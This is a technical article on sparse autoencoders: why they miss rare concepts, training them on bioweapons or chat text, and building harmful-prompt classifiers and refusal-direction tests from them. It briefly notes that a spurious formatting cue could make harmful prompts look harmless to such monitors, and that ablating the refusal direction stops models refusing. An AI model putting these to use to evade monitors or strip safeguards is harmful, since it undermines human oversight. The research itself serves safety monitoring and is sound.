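# Domain-targeted and semi-supervised sparse autoencoders for capturing rare concepts

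## How a sparse autoencoder learns features and why rare ones are left out

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into many simpler components. Researchers hope that each component will match one concept a person can recognise, such as a city, a grammatical form or an intention to deceive. They usually train the autoencoder on broad text such as web pages, without specifying in advance what it should find, and then inspect the components. These tend to include common concepts but often miss rare ones, some of which matter for the safety of AI systems. Researchers try to capture more of the rare concepts with domain-targeted sparse autoencoders, which are trained on text from a chosen subject or with extra weight on such text, and with semi-supervised ones, which add human labels for some of the concepts.

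### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers, or neurons, are poor units for interpretation because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic found that one neuron in a small one-layer model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

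Directions work better. If a layer produces 4,000 numbers per token, each token's activations are a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores each concept as one such direction. The activations move further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present, and the contributions of different concepts add up.

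A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to need far more concepts. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand, in which two concepts share a single number. The number is +1 when only the first concept is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A decoder that reads positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both occur together and cancel out. If each occurs independently on one token in 1,000, that happens on one token in a million. The decoder needs a nonlinear step to separate positive from negative values, because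 the best linear decoder captures only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one token into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry in the longer list is a latent. The value of latent $i$ is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

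where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

with a learned constant $\mathbf{c}$. The whole set of latents is called a dictionary, and the same word serves for one trained sparse autoencoder. Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a latent and for the thing in the language model that the latent is supposed to match. The two can come apart, so the distinction is worth keeping.

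Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\right].$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the total activity of the latents, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each activation is multiplied by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the latents any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training tokens. The loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful, interesting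 to people or dangerous.

To enforce sparsity, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), from Google DeepMind, directly penalizes the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Another common design keeps only the $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero.

### How researchers measure a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It was below 300 in all three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, although the largest had about 34 million latents. A lower L0 makes each token easier to interpret, but only up to a point. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with the wrong L0 fails to separate the language model's underlying features.

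Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. For the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, it was at least 65%. Some of the remaining variation is structure that a better dictionary might capture, since about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activations, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

A reconstruction can be numerically close to the original activations and still lose information the language model uses. To test for this, researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how well it predicts the next token. Loss recovered is the share of predictive performance that remains. A score of 100% means the predictions are as good as the original model's, and 0% corresponds to a baseline that varies between studies, often the model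 with those activations removed. The damage can be large. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* cites a dictionary for one layer of Pythia-70m, a small open model, whose reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

All of these figures are averages over tokens, so they barely reflect rare concepts. If a concept occurs on one token in ten million and the dictionary misses it every time, explained variance on broad text will look the same as if the dictionary had captured it, unless the concept's activations are enormous.

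Feature splitting, which often happens as a dictionary grows, divides one concept among several narrower latents. A latent for a whole subject may be replaced by several that each cover part of it, so only some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary represent new concepts. Bussmann and Leask compared small and large dictionaries in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* and found that some latents in the larger one carried new information, while others re-encoded information already in the smaller one.

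A linear probe is the standard alternative to a dictionary when someone already knows which concept they want. It is a linear classifier trained on activations from examples labeled as having or lacking the concept. Training fits a single direction whose dot product with an activation indicates whether the concept is present, so a probe finds only the concept it was trained on. A dictionary offers millions of candidate concepts at once without needing labels, but it may not include the wanted one.

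### Why frequency decides what a dictionary learns

A short calculation shows where that uncertainty comes from. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, each time moving the activations a distance $a$ along its own direction, and no other latent covers any part of that direction. If the concept has no latent of its own, it adds an error of $a^2$ on each token where it occurs, or $pa^2$ per token on average.

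Now give it a dedicated latent with a decoder direction of length one that points the right way. If the latent takes the value $f$ when the concept is present, the loss on those tokens is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The minimum lies at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The penalty makes the latent settle a little below the true strength, an effect known as shrinkage or feature suppression. Substituting this value back gives a loss of $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting that from $a^2$ and multiplying by the frequency gives the average saving from the latent:

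$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{when } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $a$ is no greater than $\lambda/2$, the best value of $f$ is zero, and the latent saves nothing at any frequency.

Suppose two concepts have equal strength, $a = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.2$. Each latent lowers the loss by 0.81 on a token where its concept occurs. If the first concept occurs on one token in 1,000, its latent lowers the average loss by 0.00081. If the second occurs on one token in 10 million, the reduction is 0.000000081, which is 10,000 times smaller. A stronger second concept could make up the difference, but the reduction grows with the square of $a - \lambda/2$, so that quantity would have to be 100 times larger. The calculation does not include what a concept means or how much harm it could signal.

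Rare concepts are left out because the number of latents is limited. With an unlimited supply, any concept stronger than $\lambda/2$ could have a latent, however rare it was, because giving it one would lower the loss. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing $N$ latents among features of different frequencies. In their simplest case, every feature is either on or off, with equal strength, and needs only one latent. The best allocation then gives the $N$ latents to the $N$ most frequent features, and widening the dictionary adds features in decreasing order of frequency. In their calculation, each latent lowers the loss by $p(1 - \lambda)$. This is slightly less than $p(1 - \lambda/2)^2$ at $a = 1$, because they assume perfect reconstruction and ignore the small gain from shrinkage.

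The calculation assumes that the concept's direction is orthogonal to everything else in the dictionary, that its strength is constant, that the encoder detects it without error, and that training reaches the best solution. Reaching that solution is harder for rare latents because, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out, the same decoder error produces a smaller update for a rarer feature. Real concepts also overlap. If latents for "chemistry" and "weapon" already reconstruct most of the activations on a passage about nerve agents, a dedicated latent can remove only part of the remaining error, which further weakens the case for a separate one. The formula for the reduction in loss is also specific to the L1 penalty. If the penalty is instead $\lambda$ for each active latent, there is no shrinkage and the reduction becomes $p(a^2 - \lambda)$,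 which is still proportional to $p$.

In theory, the amount of shrinkage does not depend on how often a latent is active. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* describes a test on Pythia-70m in which the decoder was trained further without the sparsity penalty, so that suppressed latents could grow back. The more frequent latents needed more correction. Shrinkage in that test therefore mainly affected common, weakly active latents, so it is unlikely to explain why rare ones are missing.

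Rare concepts may be left out more often than the simple model implies. Some features seem to vary continuously, like a position on a circle. A dictionary can keep lowering its loss by covering such a shape with more latents, each active on a smaller stretch. If the shape is common, those latents can reduce the loss more than latents for rare concepts would. In a simulation with one such feature, Michaud and colleagues found that a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They could not establish whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their toy experiments, the effect disappeared when the shapes also varied in distance from the origin, which may be closer to what happens in language models.

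### Coverage in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

The best-known evidence on coverage comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they passed a phrase naming the concept through the model and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

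Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many areas. Yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The model evidently represented the missing boroughs too, but the dictionary had no separate latent for them, even though it was larger than almost anyone else could afford to train.

The team then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. Names common in a stand-in for the training data almost always had a latent, while very rare ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency a little below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that still activate after training. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million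 live latents, because 65% of its latents were dead. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

This is roughly what follows from the allocation argument. Word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If concepts also follow this law and latents go to the most common ones first, the cut-off frequency should be inversely proportional to the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues mention the link to Zipf's law only as speculation.

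From this pattern they estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens got its own latent. That is about 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had, and the estimate has shaped later work. They also suggested that the training data would have to grow in proportion, if learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples. Training compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so the two increases together imply roughly 7,000 times the compute.

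The estimate is an extrapolation from common nouns and proper names, and it has weaknesses. The researchers measured frequency by searching for exact words, so a count for the metal "lead" also includes the verb. The dictionaries trained on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so the study's results don't show whether a concept was missing because it was rare in the dictionary's training data or in the model's. This matters for any remedy because a researcher can change what the dictionary trains on but usually not what the model trained on. The count of live latents may also be too low. A latent counted as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens, and a working latent for a once-in-a-billion concept would usually fail that test.

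A reconstruction can preserve at least part of a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. But a search for a New York City latent would still fail, and a monitor based on either latent alone would raise many false alarms.

### Whether the full list of features is finite enough to find

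Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that Sonnet had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the researchers, noted that the largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming a hundred or more such places per neighbourhood, he estimated that there were at least two orders of magnitude more features, each correspondingly rarer.

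There is reason to doubt that the number of features keeps climbing indefinitely, because a model's parameters hold a finite amount of information and everything it computes must use some of it. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of logical tasks, computing $m$ features takes at least on the order of $m \log m$ parameters. *Circuits in Superposition*, from Apollo Research, finds a similar limit on how many small networks can be packed into a large one, which depends on the parameter count. Some of its error calculations were wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes them with a modified construction.

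Storing features takes far fewer resources than computing them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of linearly readable features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, provided only a few are active at once. The geometry of a single layer therefore puts no practical limit on the number of features, but the model must also compute the features it stores, so its parameter count still limits how many it can have.

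Even so, the limit does little to make an exhaustive dictionary practical to train. Ignoring constant factors, Adler and Shavit's bound would allow a model with 100 billion parameters to compute around three billion features, so a dictionary of a billion latents would not be unreasonably large for it. But each latent needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both as long as the activations. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a billion latents would require about eight trillion parameters, 80 times as many as the model has.

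### Where a person can intervene

An alternative to training a dictionary large enough for every concept is to change which concepts a dictionary of ordinary size learns. Researchers can choose training data so that a concept found on one web token in ten million appears on one in a thousand. They can change the loss weights so that errors on chosen or badly reconstructed inputs count for more than they would from frequency alone. They can also supply labels and add a loss term that ties particular latents to named concepts.

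## Adding bioweapons text to the training data of a Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

Changing the dictionary's training data is the simplest of these interventions, and Anthropic's interpretability team tried it for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The team wanted latents specific to biological weapons, a subject that matters for safety but is rare in ordinary text. In a short note that September, the team reported that even the 34-million-latent dictionary had few such latents. The most relevant biology latents were broader than the team had hoped, responding to text about resources for making dangerous or illegal things, including bombs and recreational drugs.

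The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data and looked again at which latents best predicted that a prompt about biology was harmful. With the new data, the most predictive latents were specific to biological weapons.

This evidence is qualitative. The researchers described a few latents from before and after the change, but didn't count how many specific latents each dictionary had or check what the new dictionary had lost. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. They also reported no control dictionary retrained without the added text, which matters because retraining alone changes many latents. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, only about 10% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in the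 other. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to move the top latents towards exactly the subject the team had added, and the link between frequency and coverage predicts that shift.

### How mixing changes a concept's frequency

Suppose a share $s$ of the training tokens comes from the added text. If a concept has frequency $p_{\text{general}}$ in general text and $p_{\text{added}}$ in the added text, its frequency in the mixture is

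$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1 - s)\,p_{\text{general}} + s\,p_{\text{added}}.$$

A concept might occur on one token in 10 million in general text and one in 100 in the added text. If the added text makes up 10% of the training data, the concept's overall frequency is $0.9 \times 0.0000001 + 0.1 \times 0.01$, or about one token in 1,000, and almost all of those occurrences come from the added text.

| Share of added text | Frequency of the rare concept | Frequency of a concept found only in general text |
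|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 million | unchanged |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 99% of its old value |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | 90% of its old value |
| 90% | about 1 in 110 | 10% of its old value |

Making bioweapons text 1% of the training data makes the rare concept 1,000 times more frequent. Raising that share from 10% to 90% makes the concept only nine times more frequent, and cuts the amount of general text in a training run of fixed length to a ninth.

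A dedicated latent reduces the loss in proportion to how often its concept occurs, so the reduction grows 10,000-fold when bioweapons text makes up 10% of the training data. The concept's original frequency was close to the cut-off that Templeton and colleagues found for the largest Sonnet dictionary, which was slightly below one token in 12 million. At one token in 1,000, the concept should get a latent even in a much smaller dictionary. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in the Sonnet dictionaries, so at most 300,000 could each be active on one token in 1,000 or more. A dictionary with a million live latents has room for all of them.

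The number of other concepts lost from the dictionary depends mostly on how varied the added text is. Suppose that all concepts are equally strong and that the most frequent ones get latents first. Each concept that the added text makes frequent enough to get a latent then displaces one that was only just frequent enough before. Text that promotes 5,000 concepts in this way would therefore displace about 5,000 others, which is a small share of a dictionary with millions of latents. The loss could be larger in practice, because feature splitting may use more latents for finer divisions of biology.

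A theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, supports this picture. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If a dictionary has too few latents to capture every feature, and its sparsity is suitable, it approximately recovers the features most prevalent in the dictionary's training data. To test this, they trained dictionaries on five kinds of text, using activations from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Each pair of dictionaries trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Changing the data seems to replace only part of a dictionary.

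Mixing also gives the dictionary more examples to learn from. If training activations were independent, a concept of frequency $p$ would have a $(1-p)^U$ chance of never appearing among $U$ of them, as Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary of about 32,000 latents came close to its best explained variance with 40 million distinct activations, each repeated 32 times. A concept found on one token in 10 million would appear about four times among those 40 million, with a 2% chance of not appearing at all. The true chance is higher because a rare subject tends to be concentrated in a few documents. The autoencoder would see each of those four tokens 32 times, but in no new contexts. With a 10% share of targeted text, the concept would appear about 40,000 times.

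Explained variance can therefore level off long before a dictionary has been trained on enough examples of a rare concept. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with ones trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often nearly as good with far less data, but the individual latents took more data to settle. For one design on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

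### Classifiers built on the latents

In October 2024 the Anthropic team published a fuller test of the same idea, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues). They trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. Some classifiers took a dictionary's latents as input, and others took the raw activations, as an ordinary linear probe does. The team compared them on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, using a dictionary of 1 million latents for Sonnet rather than the one with 34 million. Most of the classifiers were logistic regressions. Those on latents had an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero and leaves a short list of latents for a person to inspect. All the training prompts were synthetic. The test data consisted of several synthetic sets and one written by people.

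Three choices made a large difference to the results. One was how to turn a prompt of many tokens into a single set of inputs. The researchers used either the latents active on the last token or each latent's highest value across the prompt (max-pooling). With max-pooling, classifiers on latents beat those on raw activations on every synthetic test set. On the human-written set, using the last token worked better than max-pooling. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and the researchers suspected that this helped it overfit to the synthetic data.

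The advantage on synthetic data is also partly due to a weak baseline, which takes the maximum of each raw activation across the prompt. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether its concept came up anywhere in the prompt. The maximums of raw activations don't reliably show this, because their information lies in directions across many numbers. Suppose a concept's direction is the first number minus the second, and a prompt has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). The concept is present on the first token, with a score of 2, but taking the maximum of each number separately gives (2, 2), which scores 0.

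Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this objection and tested a stronger alternative. Their attention-pooled probe learns two directions, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and computes

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activations at token $t$. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines which tokens count most. On Gemma 2 9B, max-pooled latents beat raw-activation probes that saw only the last token on 19.6% of 60 classification datasets. Once the researchers allowed attention-pooled probes as well, the figure fell to 8.7%. None of those datasets was Anthropic's, and the dictionaries were general ones, so the result weakens the comparison on bioweapons prompts without overturning it.

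The second choice concerned chat tags, which mark the user's and the assistant's parts of a conversation. The text for both the dictionary and the classifier should include or omit these tags to match the language model's own training text. Adding the missing tags to the classifier's data clearly improved classifiers trained on latents, and Bricken and colleagues found that consistency also mattered for raw activations. A dictionary with the right latents may therefore score poorly because of a difference in format.

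Oversampling biology text when training the dictionary improved the scores on every test set except the human-written one. This is the closest the work comes to measuring the benefit of targeted text. The exception matters because human-written prompts are more like what a deployed monitor would receive than synthetic prompts are.

The strongest result for latents came from test prompts rewritten in languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encodings such as base64. Performance was measured by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. With a dictionary trained on a mix of 90% biology text, the classifier on latents scored 0.96, against 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. The gap was wider than on the original prompts. In one example, putting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia into text-message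 spelling changed the raw-activation classifier's verdict but not the latent classifier's.

The comparison does not show how much of that 0.06 came from the 90% mix, since the raw activations are the same whatever the dictionary is trained on. Measuring the mix's effect would require a second dictionary trained without the biology text and tested on the same prompts.

Results from other tests are mixed on whether latents generalize to new kinds of input better than raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found them worse overall on eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English prompts, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes beat dictionaries on harmful requests. The interpretability company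 Goodfire found the opposite when it built a detector of personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, classifiers trained only on synthetic messages generalized better to real ones when they used latents. Its dictionary was small, with 32,768 latents, and was trained on broad English and Japanese text, so oversampling cannot explain the advantage. Goodfire suggested several reasons for the difference from earlier work, including less feature splitting in a small dictionary and a larger gap between its training and test data.

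Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the dictionary's reconstruction error, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct. This classifier performed about as well as the ones trained on latents or raw activations, so some information about harmfulness remained outside the latents even though the dictionary's training data included bioweapons text. They tentatively suggested that shrinkage may leave a little of each concept in the error.

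The researchers considered raw activations a strong baseline, and probably the better choice when accuracy matters more than seeing what a classifier relies on.

### A spurious link between academic formatting and harmlessness

Inspecting the classifier did reveal a fault in the data. The team examined the text that activated the most heavily weighted latents and found one that responded to instructions about the format of an academic publication. Its weight was large and negative, so such instructions made the classifier more likely to label a prompt harmless. The latent was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless prompts.

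The latent was working correctly, since the prompts did contain formatting instructions. But in the synthetic data, those instructions correlated with harmlessness, although they have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, scores fell on all but two of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. Some of the classifier's apparent skill on synthetic prompts had therefore come from this correlation, which the training and test data shared. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same correlation, and someone could exploit it to make harmful prompts look harmless to either classifier.

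Bricken and colleagues thought latents were particularly good for finding such links. Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that an ordinary probe can reveal them too. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they noticed a latent that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then ran a raw-activation probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found it most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw in the dataset. A dictionary still has the practical advantage of separating influences on a classifier that a probe blends into one direction.

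The same regularities can affect a dictionary, even though it trains without labels and so cannot learn that formatting means harmlessness. Mixing in synthetic text raises the frequency of everything in it, including the habits of the model that generated it. If a stock phrase covers 10% of the synthetic tokens and synthetic text makes up 10% of the mix, the phrase covers 1% of all tokens. That makes it ten times as common as the weapons concept in the earlier calculation, and the dictionary is more likely to learn a latent for it. The problem is worse if the phrase and the concept always occur together, because a dictionary cannot separate two features that are always active on the same inputs, as Peng and colleagues point out. It may learn one latent for the combination, which looks specific to the subject during training but responds weakly when a person writes about that subject in other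 words.

### Later work on synthetic training text

Training the dictionary on text from the language model under study avoids introducing another generator's habits. Cho and colleagues generated this text by giving each model only the marker that begins a text and letting it continue freely. In 12 of 18 comparisons, classifiers did better on latents from these dictionaries than on latents from dictionaries trained on web text. But for all five models compared, the latents were less reproducible across random starts than those from dictionaries trained on the Pile, a large public text collection.

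The share of latents that matched across random starts also depended on which model generated the text. For the open model Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% with text from the model itself and 23% with text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B. This method does little for rare concepts on its own, because a model's unguided output seldom covers subjects that were rare in its training data. A researcher would still have to prompt the model towards the subject, so the variety of the prompts would matter again.

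The most detailed evidence on variety comes from linear probes. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on several kinds of conversation. For a typical kind, a probe made half its eventual improvement with only about 7 to 11 examples of that kind. The total amount of data needed depended on how much examples of one kind helped with the others. For detecting harmful replies, probes trained without the kind being tested still achieved 90% of the improvement. With real conversations instead, the figure was 76%, so synthetic text made the kinds look more interchangeable than they were.

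A dictionary probably needs many more examples than a probe, because it is trained without labels that specify which direction to find. But the variety of examples should matter at least as much as their number. If the added text never mentions a concept, $p_{\text{added}}$ is zero and mixing makes that concept slightly rarer than before, however many synthetic documents the researchers generate.

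Dictionaries can also help researchers choose what text to generate. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a dictionary trained on about 711,000 user queries to estimate which features a task involves, then uses the features missing from the existing data to guide the writing of new examples. This approach is limited for rare concepts because it can reveal a gap only where the dictionary already has a latent. The 34-million-latent Sonnet dictionary could not have been used to identify most of the bioweapons concepts it lacked, and the Anthropic researchers had to know what subject they were looking for.

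## Training on chat data to find the refusal direction

Anthropic's team had no independent way to check that it had found the right latents for bioweapons. It could only read the text that activated them or build classifiers on them. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this behaviour allows a stricter test because researchers can find a direction in the activations that controls it without using a dictionary.

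Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did so for 13 open chat models. They ran each model on a set $H$ of 128 harmful instructions and a set $S$ of 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations $\mathbf{x}(t)$ for each instruction $t$ at a token just after the instruction, before the reply begins. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

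$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} \mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \mathbf{x}(t).$$

They computed the refusal direction at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the version that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

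The refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ provides a test of a dictionary that does not depend on how anyone interprets its latents. If refusal is one of the concepts the model uses, a good dictionary should be able to reconstruct $\mathbf{r}$ from a few latents, and those latents should activate on requests the model is about to refuse.

### Two dictionaries that differ only in their training text

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries for chat models with dictionaries for the corresponding base models, the versions before chat training. All the dictionaries were trained on the Pile. For two open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's dictionary worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own. But both Mistral dictionaries reconstructed activations less well on instructions and replies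 than on the Pile, which suggested that the training text was the problem.

The same team tested this later in the year on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They trained two dictionaries on the middle layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens. One used the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots, with all other settings the same. They put the Pile text into Qwen's chat format, as if each passage were a user's instruction. Both dictionaries were therefore trained on text with chat tags, so the kind of format mismatch that had hurt Anthropic's classifiers cannot explain the difference between them.

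| Dictionary's training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on, with fewer active latents. The results are nearly symmetrical, so training on chat data did not produce a better dictionary in general.

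The team then passed the activations for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each dictionary and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The decoder's constant cancels out, which leaves

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. The chat-trained dictionary's version was much closer to the true direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.

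A close reconstruction is of limited use if it uses hundreds of latents. To measure sparsity, the team kept only the $k$ latents with the largest $\Delta_i$, positive or negative, refitted their weights by least squares, and computed the remaining error as a share of the squared length of $\mathbf{r}$. More than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary were needed to get a lower error than a single latent from the chat-trained one.

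The chat-trained dictionary's top latents were also easier to interpret. The two with the largest positive $\Delta_i$ responded to the chat tags at the end of a harmful request, one of them often when the request was sexual. The third responded to the same tags after harmless instructions. The Pile dictionary had a similar latent for harmless instructions, but the two with the largest positive $\Delta_i$ were harder to connect with refusal. One responded to chat tags, often at the end of the assistant's reply, and the other to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general, since it often responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" anywhere in the request. The team based these interpretations, which it called shallow, on the most strongly activating examples in about 4 million tokens of chat.

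They attributed the difference to frequency. The Pile has plenty of text about bombs and terrorists but few requests for help making a bomb or becoming a terrorist. A third dictionary, trained only on the users' side of the LMSYS conversations (about 100 million tokens), fits this explanation. Its training data included harmful requests but none of the refusals that followed them, and it also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did.

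The best chat-trained latent was also more effective than the best Pile latent for steering the model away from refusing.

### Dataset against model checkpoint

The chat-trained dictionary differs from an ordinary general dictionary in both data and model, since general dictionaries are usually trained on a base model's activations on web text. To separate the two effects, the team trained another pair of dictionaries on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on LMSYS and one on the Pile. They tested all four dictionaries against the chat model's refusal direction.

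The dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, and its closest single latent was also a better match. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice of model. The base model's activations on conversations are already enough for a dictionary to learn something close to the refusal direction.

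This may not hold for every pair of models. In their earlier work, Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries did not transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differed by an unusually large amount. Where dictionaries do transfer, adapting one takes little training. The team trained Mistral's base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, after which it reconstructed those activations about as well as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

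How the conversations are fed to the model can also matter. Standard training joins unrelated texts into long blocks, so the model reads one conversation in the context of another. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept the conversations separate. On the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, they rated 21.1% of the resulting latents as high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two baselines.

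### How far the result extends

The refusal experiment used one very small model and the older L1 design. The team trained only one dictionary for each combination of text and model. Different random starting values alone can change many of the latents, so the figure of 32 latents could easily have been different in a second run.

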